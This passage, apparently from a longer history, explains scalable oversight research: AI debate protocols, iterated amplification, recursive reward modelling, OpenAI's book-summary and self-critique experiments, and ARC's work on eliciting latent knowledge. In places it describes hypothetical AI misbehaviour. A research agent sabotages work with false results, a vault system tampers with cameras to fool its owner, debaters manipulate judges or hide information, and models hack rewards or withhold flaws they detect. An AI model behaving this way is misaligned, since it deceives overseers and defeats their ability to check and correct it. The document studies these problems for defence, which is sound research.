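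*Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Amelia Glaese and colleagues, 2022) presented a chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers broke good behaviour down into separate rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. People who were asked to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded 8% of the time. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Debate could also have people judge one narrow point at a time and ask questions in a dialogue, as they did with Sparrow.

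By then Irving thought the 2018 proposal was wrong to keep the judge silent. He wanted judges to ask questions, as in one of his trials with Askell, and to say what they currently believed. Filan worried that this would also teach a dishonest debater how to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe if a malicious debater's only handicap was a poor understanding of people. He wanted honesty to be the winning strategy even when both sides played well.

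Sparrow also gave him a reason to distrust good behaviour in familiar situations. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that the model avoided racist statements when answering factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry as well.

None of these systems used debate. They were useful products of the wider plan, but Irving admitted to Filan that most of the uncertainty about debate remained. He also thought a full solution would need both debate and ELK. He saw ELK as a way to get a model to explain itself honestly at all, while his own work aimed to make explanations short enough to check when a model had drawn on, say, 100 terabytes of data.

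### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the problem of obfuscated arguments had shown how much the theory depended on that. At DeepMind, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption for the honest debater in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They also allowed for judges who don't always give the same answer, and counted how many judgements the protocol needs, because human time is limited.

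They modelled a task as a program, M, that runs for T steps and consults human judgement at some of them. The program need not be computer code. It could be a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as a procedure for reviewing a scientific paper. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice claims that M ends with the answer "yes" and Bob says it doesn't:

1. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through.
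2. Bob, who has run the program himself, compares this with his own result. If Alice's version is wrong, her mistake lies in the first half. If it is right, the mistake lies in the second.
3. Bob asks for the midpoint of the half with the mistake, and they continue until only one step is in dispute.
4. The judge checks that step, and that each memory state Alice gave along the way is a valid one.

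This is the same halving as in the prime-counting example, where Bob always knows which half to pick because he can run the whole program. He doesn't know which half to pick when the argument is obfuscated.

The full theorem covers every problem that an algorithm can solve in T steps, including algorithms that make random choices, which the 2018 halving trick could not handle. The honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, which is close to the work of solving the problem directly. The protocol requires human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the program is. The honest debater wins with a significantly higher probability even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly" efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part with a reasonable amount of work.

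The limitation lies in T, because the debaters must be able to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, even though the judge will look at only a small part of it. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate originally appealed because nobody would have to do this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore avoided obfuscated arguments by restricting debate to problems where they don't arise. They listed the general case as future work, along with biases that all judges share.

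### Weak models as judges

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate on large language models (LLMs) in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Strong models debated, and weaker models stood in for human judges. The researchers compared debate with two baselines. In the first, called consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In the second, the judge answers alone.

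Some tasks were questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The others tested mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation, where the judge was at a disadvantage mostly because it was less capable than the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to defend. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat in this setup, because a judge whose consultant must defend a wrong answer never sees the case for the right one. In a fairer comparison, where the models chose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Judges did better with debate than alone on the reading questions, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had found.

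The clearest gain therefore came from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked. This is useful, but scalable oversight is mainly needed when the judge has the material but can't follow it. The results on those tasks are weak evidence for debate, but they are also fairly weak evidence against it because the models were poor debaters. Two years later, Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy still collapsed after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can debate for hours.

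*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found what its title says. If that holds generally, experiments like Kenton's may underestimate how much debate would help a human judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to arguments too long to write out. One of their examples shows why these are so hard to judge. Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that she is wrong about at least one range. But no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so Bob can't say which range it is, and under the old rules he loses.

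The new protocol no longer asks Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true:

1. Alice gives her answer to a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
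4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles which subclaims count as true for the moment, and therefore whether the larger claim would be true.
5. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
7. In the last round a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Bob's probability is scored against the verdict.

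Alice's reward in each round is

s × a × (m − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the random draw makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. Alice's accusation, a, is −1 for "too high", 1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". The stake, s, grows from round to round. Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose he gave the main claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. If she said "too low", she loses as much.

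In the prime number example, suppose there are ten ranges and exactly one contains a factor. Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his original view that the number is not prime, and it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to pick a range. She can't find the one with the factor either, so she will probably pick one that has no factor, and Bob's 90% will be off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick inside that range, his error shrinks to one point at most, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

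She also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn from Bob's first estimate matches hers. When Bob's estimates are good, she can earn this reward regularly only by answering correctly.

### Why Bob can keep up, and when Alice can't

In the central step of the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over many questions. He needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. They constructed his strategy by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them wherever Alice could still spot an error, which takes only a small number of corrections.

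The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but it does not give researchers a way to train him, because each correction in the proof requires the true answers, which would take an enormous amount of computation to find. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and more than a billion with ten, so Alice has to work with few subclaims at a time.

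An honest Alice wins for a different reason. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until the human judge contradicts him or switch to the truth at some point, which makes his numbers inconsistent. The stakes rise fast enough for that one round to outweigh everything she lost before it. But there is a way out for Bob if he can spread a large lie over many subclaims, with only a tiny error in each. To rule this out, the theorem needs an assumption called stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

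P(the main claim's verdict changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts, and lower values are better. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support that conclusion, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error would change it, so ρ = 50. A mathematical proof in which all q steps must hold has ρ = q, so stability does not help there.

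The protocol rejects a true answer if Alice has only an unstable argument for it. Debate is therefore useful only when Alice has a stable argument, but the protection against dishonest provers does not depend on stability, because instability does not help a lie succeed. Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), adds that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It leaves open how often this happens in practice and whether a human judge could tell that the pieces are independent.

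The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof with a definition based on each subclaim's overall probability. They joined the paper as authors, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected result.

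### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's physics debates, wrote the most detailed response, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments, and she called the paper's title a bit misleading.

Barnes's main point was that she had always understood the problem as recognising honest arguments. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject true answers that depend on long, delicate arguments. Prover-estimator debate rejects those answers too, and Barnes said it did not solve the examples in her original post. She also thought the stability condition was strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

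Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still work. Obfuscated arguments could be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Her debaters in the physics experiments might have won more often if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Or a better protocol might detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there was one. Mathematicians checking a proof, for instance, can often tell quickly that a proposed step is false, even if the full proof is very long.

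Irving agreed with Barnes. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and said the Institute hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets designed to expose the problem. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges and require them to get the right answer very reliably. A statistically significant improvement over a baseline would not impress her, because measuring one takes many cheap, shallow debates.

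Jacob Pfau, a member of the Institute's alignment team, disagreed. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments did not know that these arguments only threaten honest provers, so the result should change their views significantly. He also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a small Bob exists. He proposed a test in which debaters who have read a proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The judge can't see the proof, and the dishonest debater may offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural.

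Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is much stronger, or a very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Barnes has the stronger case in the main dispute. Under its assumptions, the protocol removes the liar's advantage, which no earlier protocol had done for arguments too long to write out. But Barnes and Christiano had set out to separate good long arguments from bad ones, and a true argument still loses if it is unstable. Irving's later assessment is close to hers. In June 2026, a year after publishing the protocol, he told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

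### Debate in a safety case

At the Institute, Irving also worked on what debate would have to achieve before anyone could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving outlined one in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). Their example was an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate to be honest, and continue training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

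- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest during use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Prover-estimator debate addresses the second claim but does little to establish the first, because a model may never learn to play well, or may avoid trying the moves that training would reward. The fourth claim is necessary because the theorem guarantees honest answers only on average. This kind of debate might be enough for research in which no single false result is disastrous, but not for a decision where one wrong answer could be catastrophic.

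The safety case also depends on the human judges. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Brown-Cohen and Irving summary, described judges who always rate cheerful claims as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely, a bias Alice could exploit through her choice of subclaims. Irving accepted the objection, explaining that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process of human judgement, so if people would reach the wrong conclusion even with unlimited time, debate will reach it faster. He was especially worried about AI companies using scalable oversight to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety ideas. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed systematic human error among the gaps in the safety case, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in their subclaims.

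### New results in 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The result shows that a judge's reading time need not limit debate. But it assumes, as the 2018 debate paper did, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it does not address the problem of obfuscated arguments.

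The October result bears directly on the dispute with Barnes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice might defend a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of 99 published papers support it. If most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching a false one by checking one of those 66 papers at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the conclusion, and Bob might have to check them all. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

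Each paper can itself need a debate, so the chance of catching a lie falls with every level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob catches a lie at least once in 1,024 attempts on average. Being confident of catching one therefore takes thousands of debates, but checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average, and Bob's honest strategy no longer depends on how Alice plays.

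Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's answers to questions, needs at least about as many queries as theirs to find a false subclaim. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated judges this way. Better rules alone will therefore not make debate work for the unstable arguments that Barnes cared about. Researchers would have to make further assumptions about how human judgements fit together or what the debaters know.

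*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgements replace those of people. Models trained through debate did less reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, this was the first such evidence. The review also cites work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate training now has some measurable benefits, but mostly on tasks with answers that researchers can check automatically, and debate would be most valuable on tasks without such answers.

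### Resolution

Irving left the Institute in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the United States. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Irving had launched a new nonprofit, then called Sequent and soon renamed Resolution. It brought together researchers from the Institute's alignment team, including Pfau, and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

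Debate is now one part of a larger programme at Resolution, which plans to work on several approaches at once, any of which might fail, and to use AI systems to speed up the research. Its scalable oversight work covers debate and amplification. Other groups will study how neural networks learn, what models know, and why traits in a model's personality tend to occur together. The founders expect each subject to fill gaps in the others. For example, a proof that honesty is the best strategy in debate is useless if training never leads models to that strategy, and a theory of learning might show whether training will do so.

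Irving told Reed in an interview on 29 June 2026 that AI companies did hardly any theoretical work on alignment because experiments had served them so well. He doubted that experiments on today's models would show how systems beyond human ability behave. The founders had considered joining one of the companies, which would have given them access to the most advanced models, but chose to stay independent. They thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches, and that they could more easily speak out loudly from outside if they found only obstacles to alignment.

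## Iterated amplification and its continuation inside OpenAI

Iterated amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent to expose a model's mistakes. OpenAI published its first experiments with the method in the same year as the debate proposal. After the split, its alignment team applied the idea in two language model projects, one on summarising whole books and one on writing critiques.

### The training loop

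A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is being driven well. But nobody can reliably judge which of two plans for a city's transit system is better, and building one to find out would take ten years. Developers often use a measurable substitute, such as user satisfaction, and a system trained hard on that measure may learn to fool its users.

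Amplification assembles a signal for such tasks from smaller judgements that people can make. With a human H and a model X, one round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question, such as which transit plan is better.
2. H asks copies of X smaller questions, one after another. What would each plan cost? Which neighbourhoods would it serve badly?
3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
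4. X trains to give that answer directly, without the steps in between.
5. H starts again with the improved X.

Researchers call the first three steps amplification and the fourth distillation, so the method is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

The loop can start with X answering at random. H ignores X at first and answers whatever a person can answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to tackle slightly harder questions, and X learns from the results. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculated how quickly X's ability grows if H always consults two copies of it. The first useful model imitates one person, the next imitates a person with two such helpers, and after n rounds the model imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds.

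X trains only on questions and final answers, so it does not have to work the way that group would and may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. They also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so H had to do only a sample of this work.

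DeepMind's AlphaZero improves in a similar way. It uses its network to search through many possible continuations of a game, finds better moves than the network would pick without search, and trains the network to predict those moves. But the rules of Go determine who won, while in amplification the only standard for a good answer is the way H puts the pieces together.

### What has to hold in each round

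The case for safety resembles a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned and every round preserves alignment, the last model is aligned too, however capable it has become. Cotra listed what this requires:

- **Distillation preserves alignment.** Training a fast copy of a trustworthy overseer must not give the copy new aims or drop something the overseer values.
- **Amplification preserves alignment.** Many trustworthy copies working together must not end up pursuing something that none of them would pursue alone.
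- **People can keep delegating.** At least some people, with enough time, memory and assistants as able as themselves, can eventually solve any problem that a far more intelligent system could solve.

Cotra thought these conditions were necessary but probably not sufficient. Ought, a nonprofit, was gathering evidence on the last two. Success in early rounds is only weak evidence about later ones, since a model may behave well only because it cannot yet do much harm.

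The first condition depends on how X trains. A model that imitates H and its helpers stays close to what they would have done, but a model that seeks a high score from them can find answers that merely please them. The commenter who worked out the size of the group considered imitation safe and the version with rewards unsafe. Irving noted in his 2019 slides that pure imitation stays closer to the human, but he doubted that it would be enough. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need rewards, so they did not expect to rely mainly on imitation, the version that is easier to trust.

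*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which X learns by imitation. As an extra safeguard, H and the copies inspect the model in training each time the imitation target changes.

### Five toy problems

In the 2018 experiments, a short program took the place of the human, H, and the five tasks were puzzles whose answers the researchers could check.

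One puzzle works like a game with 64 numbered seats and a rule that tells the person in each seat where to move next. An example question is where the person in seat 5 will be after 40 moves. The program splits this into where that person will be after 20 moves and where someone starting from there will be after 20 more. It can look up single moves, so it can answer questions about two or three moves without help. X learns to answer those first, then questions about four to seven moves, and so on up to 63. Nobody ever tells X the right answer to a long question. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

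X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. The smaller number matters because people would do the splitting in a real application, and they could never supply tens of millions of examples.

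X lost some accuracy at every level because it was always a little less accurate than the combination of program and copies it imitated, and because answering a question about 40 moves requires two correct answers about 20 moves. If X gets the shorter questions right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right about 98% of the time. The losses on these puzzles stayed small enough for X to learn the tasks.

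The results show that the loop can be stable without an outside source of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), said that using a real person would have introduced complications and that the team planned to do so later.

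### Recursive reward modelling

A month later, DeepMind published a closely related proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Under this proposal, people train a first agent, A₁, with ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps them evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

In the basic form of amplification the helpers answer parts of the question. Here they help a person judge an answer that another agent has produced, so nobody has to know how to divide up the task itself. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take people far too long, so their assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. People judge the drafts with this help, a reward model learns from their verdicts, and the agent writing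 the novel trains on the reward model's scores.

Leike and colleagues called their method an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They admitted that this fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to check as to find, but thought it would hold again if the agent also had to explain its answer. The evaluation must also cover every aspect of the result, since the agent being trained can do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. For example, if no assistant checks a novel for plagiarism, a copied one could get the highest score.

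*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that even with a good reward model, people would need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent to prevent deceptive behaviour in either.

### Summarising whole books

Reflection spent most of its effort in late 2020 on a project it published the following September. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the project as a specific form of iterated amplification that could also count as recursive reward modelling. Six of the seven authors had been members of Reflection, and the seventh was Leike, who succeeded Christiano as the team's manager. The acknowledgements thank Irving, Barnes and Dario Amodei for their thinking about the research agenda.

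Books were a good test because judging a book summary takes a lot of time but no special expertise. The people on the project needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

In a simplified version, a 100,000-word book splits into 100 pieces of 1,000 words, and each piece gets a 100-word summary. Together the summaries make 10,000 words, or ten new pieces of 1,000. Summarising those in the same way leaves 1,000 words, and one last summary covers the whole book. Splitting the task this way means people make 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 judgements, none of which requires reading the whole book.

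The cost is that there are now 111 places to go wrong. If each judgement fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^111 ≈ 0.33

Raising this to 90% would require each judgement to fail only about once in a thousand times. One bad summary of a minor scene may not matter much, but a mistake about who committed the murder will spoil every summary built on it.

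A program split each of the real books into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model summarised each piece, then summarised its own summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after two more levels. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, as context for the story so far. The same version of GPT-3 wrote the summaries at every level.

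About 70 people supplied the training data for the team's projects, according to *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. For the books, labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, as they had with Reddit posts. At the higher levels, labellers judged each new summary only against the summaries from the level below, so they had no way to notice if the model had invented something at the bottom. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labellers consult the original text, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labellers' task.

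For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Many read like a list of events, and whole-book summaries got lower ratings than summaries at any single step.

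Human feedback clearly improved the lower-level summaries, but there was disappointingly little sign that it improved the higher-level ones, where amplification is supposed to be most useful. Wu and colleagues trained one model only on the first dozen or so pieces of each book and the one summary that combines them. It did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level. Of the models trained on every level, the last and most heavily trained was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected, among other things, that muddled lower-level summaries had made the labellers' comparisons less reliable, since labellers agreed less when the text they were given was less coherent. They could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

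### Models that criticise their own answers

The next project aimed to help people judge whole answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to answer questions about short texts and to point out flaws in the answers. In one example, a model asked to summarise a story's setting describes it as a medieval kingdom, and the critique adds that the kingdom is in a video game.

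To measure the benefit, they asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in an answer. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. They were also stricter, finding fault with 78% of the model's answers and rating them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for labellers working alone.

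More complaints are not necessarily better ones, so Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write misleading answers, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and to record what the flaw was.

| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the answer's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

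The model's suggestions did not noticeably lead labellers to accept false criticisms, and they made deliberate deception harder, though more than half of the deceptions still succeeded. A person could do the base task in about ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people can't judge even with plenty of time.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws. But a critic is only useful if it reports the problems it can detect. To measure whether the model did so, the team had it produce two answers and compared two ways of choosing between them. Either the model estimated which answer was less likely to contain a flaw, or it wrote a critique of each and a person judged how serious the criticism was. If the model's own estimates pick better answers, it can detect more than its critiques convey.

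On the summaries, the models' estimates did better than their critiques. The gap was about the same size in small and large models, so greater capability alone did not close it. Among the artificial tasks, there was a similar gap on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better than the estimates on addition and reading comprehension. Hidden knowledge of errors may not explain all of the gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and mark the answer down without having found anything wrong with it.

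They listed this among the limits of their approach, because better critiques won't reveal a problem that a model can't put into words. They cited ARC's first report on ELK for the view that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. OpenAI later returned to critiques with CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code.

### Tasks that resist splitting

An error from the book project illustrates the main objection to all these methods. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

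More context would have fixed that mistake, but other cases are harder. A detail in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small remarks, each too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, so the first level of summaries omits a central theme of the book. Saunders and colleagues raised the related problem that smaller questions are not always simpler. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a person may need answers to difficult economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

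Christiano and colleagues had replied to the general objection in 2018, arguing that a task need not be split efficiently, or even well. If ten copies of a model do 10% better together than one copy does alone, the model has something to learn from. The copies also have some advantages over a human organisation. They can work one after another on tasks that don't divide neatly, and they have no careers or office politics to manage. The finished model can also treat a problem as a whole, even if the problem was split up during training.

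This reply is reasonable, but the book project could not benefit from it. A fixed program split the text, so nobody could clear up the proposal by asking where the characters were at the time. No model learned to summarise a whole book in one go, either. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to split the task might avoid some of the errors, but probably not those caused by clues scattered thinly through a book.

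### Errors that add up

Leike and colleagues had left open whether one agent's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next. They hoped to make training self-correcting, for instance by using several agents at once or training some to look for mistakes. The critiques were a step toward this. In the simplified book, a critic that caught half of all failures would raise the chance of a flawless result from 33% to 57%. Wu and colleagues also found that extra training on the lowest level generally improved ratings at the next one, so errors at the lowest level are at least worth fixing.

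A critic can remove only the errors it can find, though, so it would miss obfuscated arguments. Correlated failures are also worse than independent ones. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so the same false belief may appear in many parts of the tree at once, and a critic built from the same model may have it too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, had a broader objection. He had praised the team's work on Reddit summaries as relevant to real alignment problems, but Christiano reported in the comments on his own 2020 hiring post that Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed". As Christiano understood him, the plan only moved the most important difficulties into its vaguest part. Christiano thought the approach might still work. The later experiments don't settle the disagreement, because none tested whether alignment survives repeated rounds in a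 model able to deceive its overseers.

### How much of the scheme OpenAI tested

Each project tested some parts of the original proposal and left out others.

| | Toy problems, 2018 | Books, 2021 | Critiques, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A program | A program | Nobody |
| People make the judgements | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model trains on judgements made with its help | Yes, with a program as judge | Yes | No |
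| The process repeats | Yes | Yes, up the levels of the book | No |
| One model learns to do the whole task directly | Yes | No | Yes, from human examples |
| People could not do the task unaided | No | No, but it would take them over 12 hours | No |

No column includes the central idea of iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard problem as they see fit and a model learns from the result over many rounds. Saunders and colleagues named the missing step as future work, in which they would train the model on judgements made with the help of critiques, then train critics of the critics. OpenAI did establish the narrower but useful result that people can supervise a long task through short pieces, and that a model can help them notice errors they would otherwise miss.

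OpenAI has mostly stopped using the name "iterated amplification". Its later work on critiques and on weak-to-strong generalisation (how strong models learn from weaker supervisors) went by other names. Resolution still includes amplification in its plans for scalable oversight.

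## Eliciting latent knowledge at the Alignment Research Center

After leaving OpenAI to do more theoretical work, Christiano returned to the open problem from his 2020 hiring post, which was how human overseers could use what a model had learned in training. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), posted on 26 April, he wrote that he hoped to build a small theory team and that leading AI laboratories had a good chance of putting its results into practice. A few days later, in an *AMA* on LessWrong, he listed how "alien" the knowledge of AI systems will be among the important questions that nobody had written up well. He also gave about 50–50 odds that someone could develop an algorithm that should, in theory, align powerful systems. Most people around him thought this unlikely but were glad for him to try.

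Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in ARC's own write-up, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), published a year after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

### The diamond in the vault

The ELK report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery. A model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

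Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage looked just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system would then search for plans that fool all of them, and Christiano and his co-authors did not want safety to depend on the owner staying ahead of the system. They argued that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not predict the footage so accurately. If people could ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and get an honest answer, they would reject the plan without having to understand how it worked.

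The developers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

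| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two cases but not the third, because people would label it wrongly. So the data give no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes, and penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

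Translating a predictor's concepts into human ones can be simple. A predictor might record what is at every point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country. The translator then only has to find the diamond among the points and pick the description that fits. But a predictor's concepts might not match human ones in any way that a person would recognise. Christiano and his co-authors called the search for the right match ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. They concentrated on this part of ELK, though they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

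### Builder and breaker

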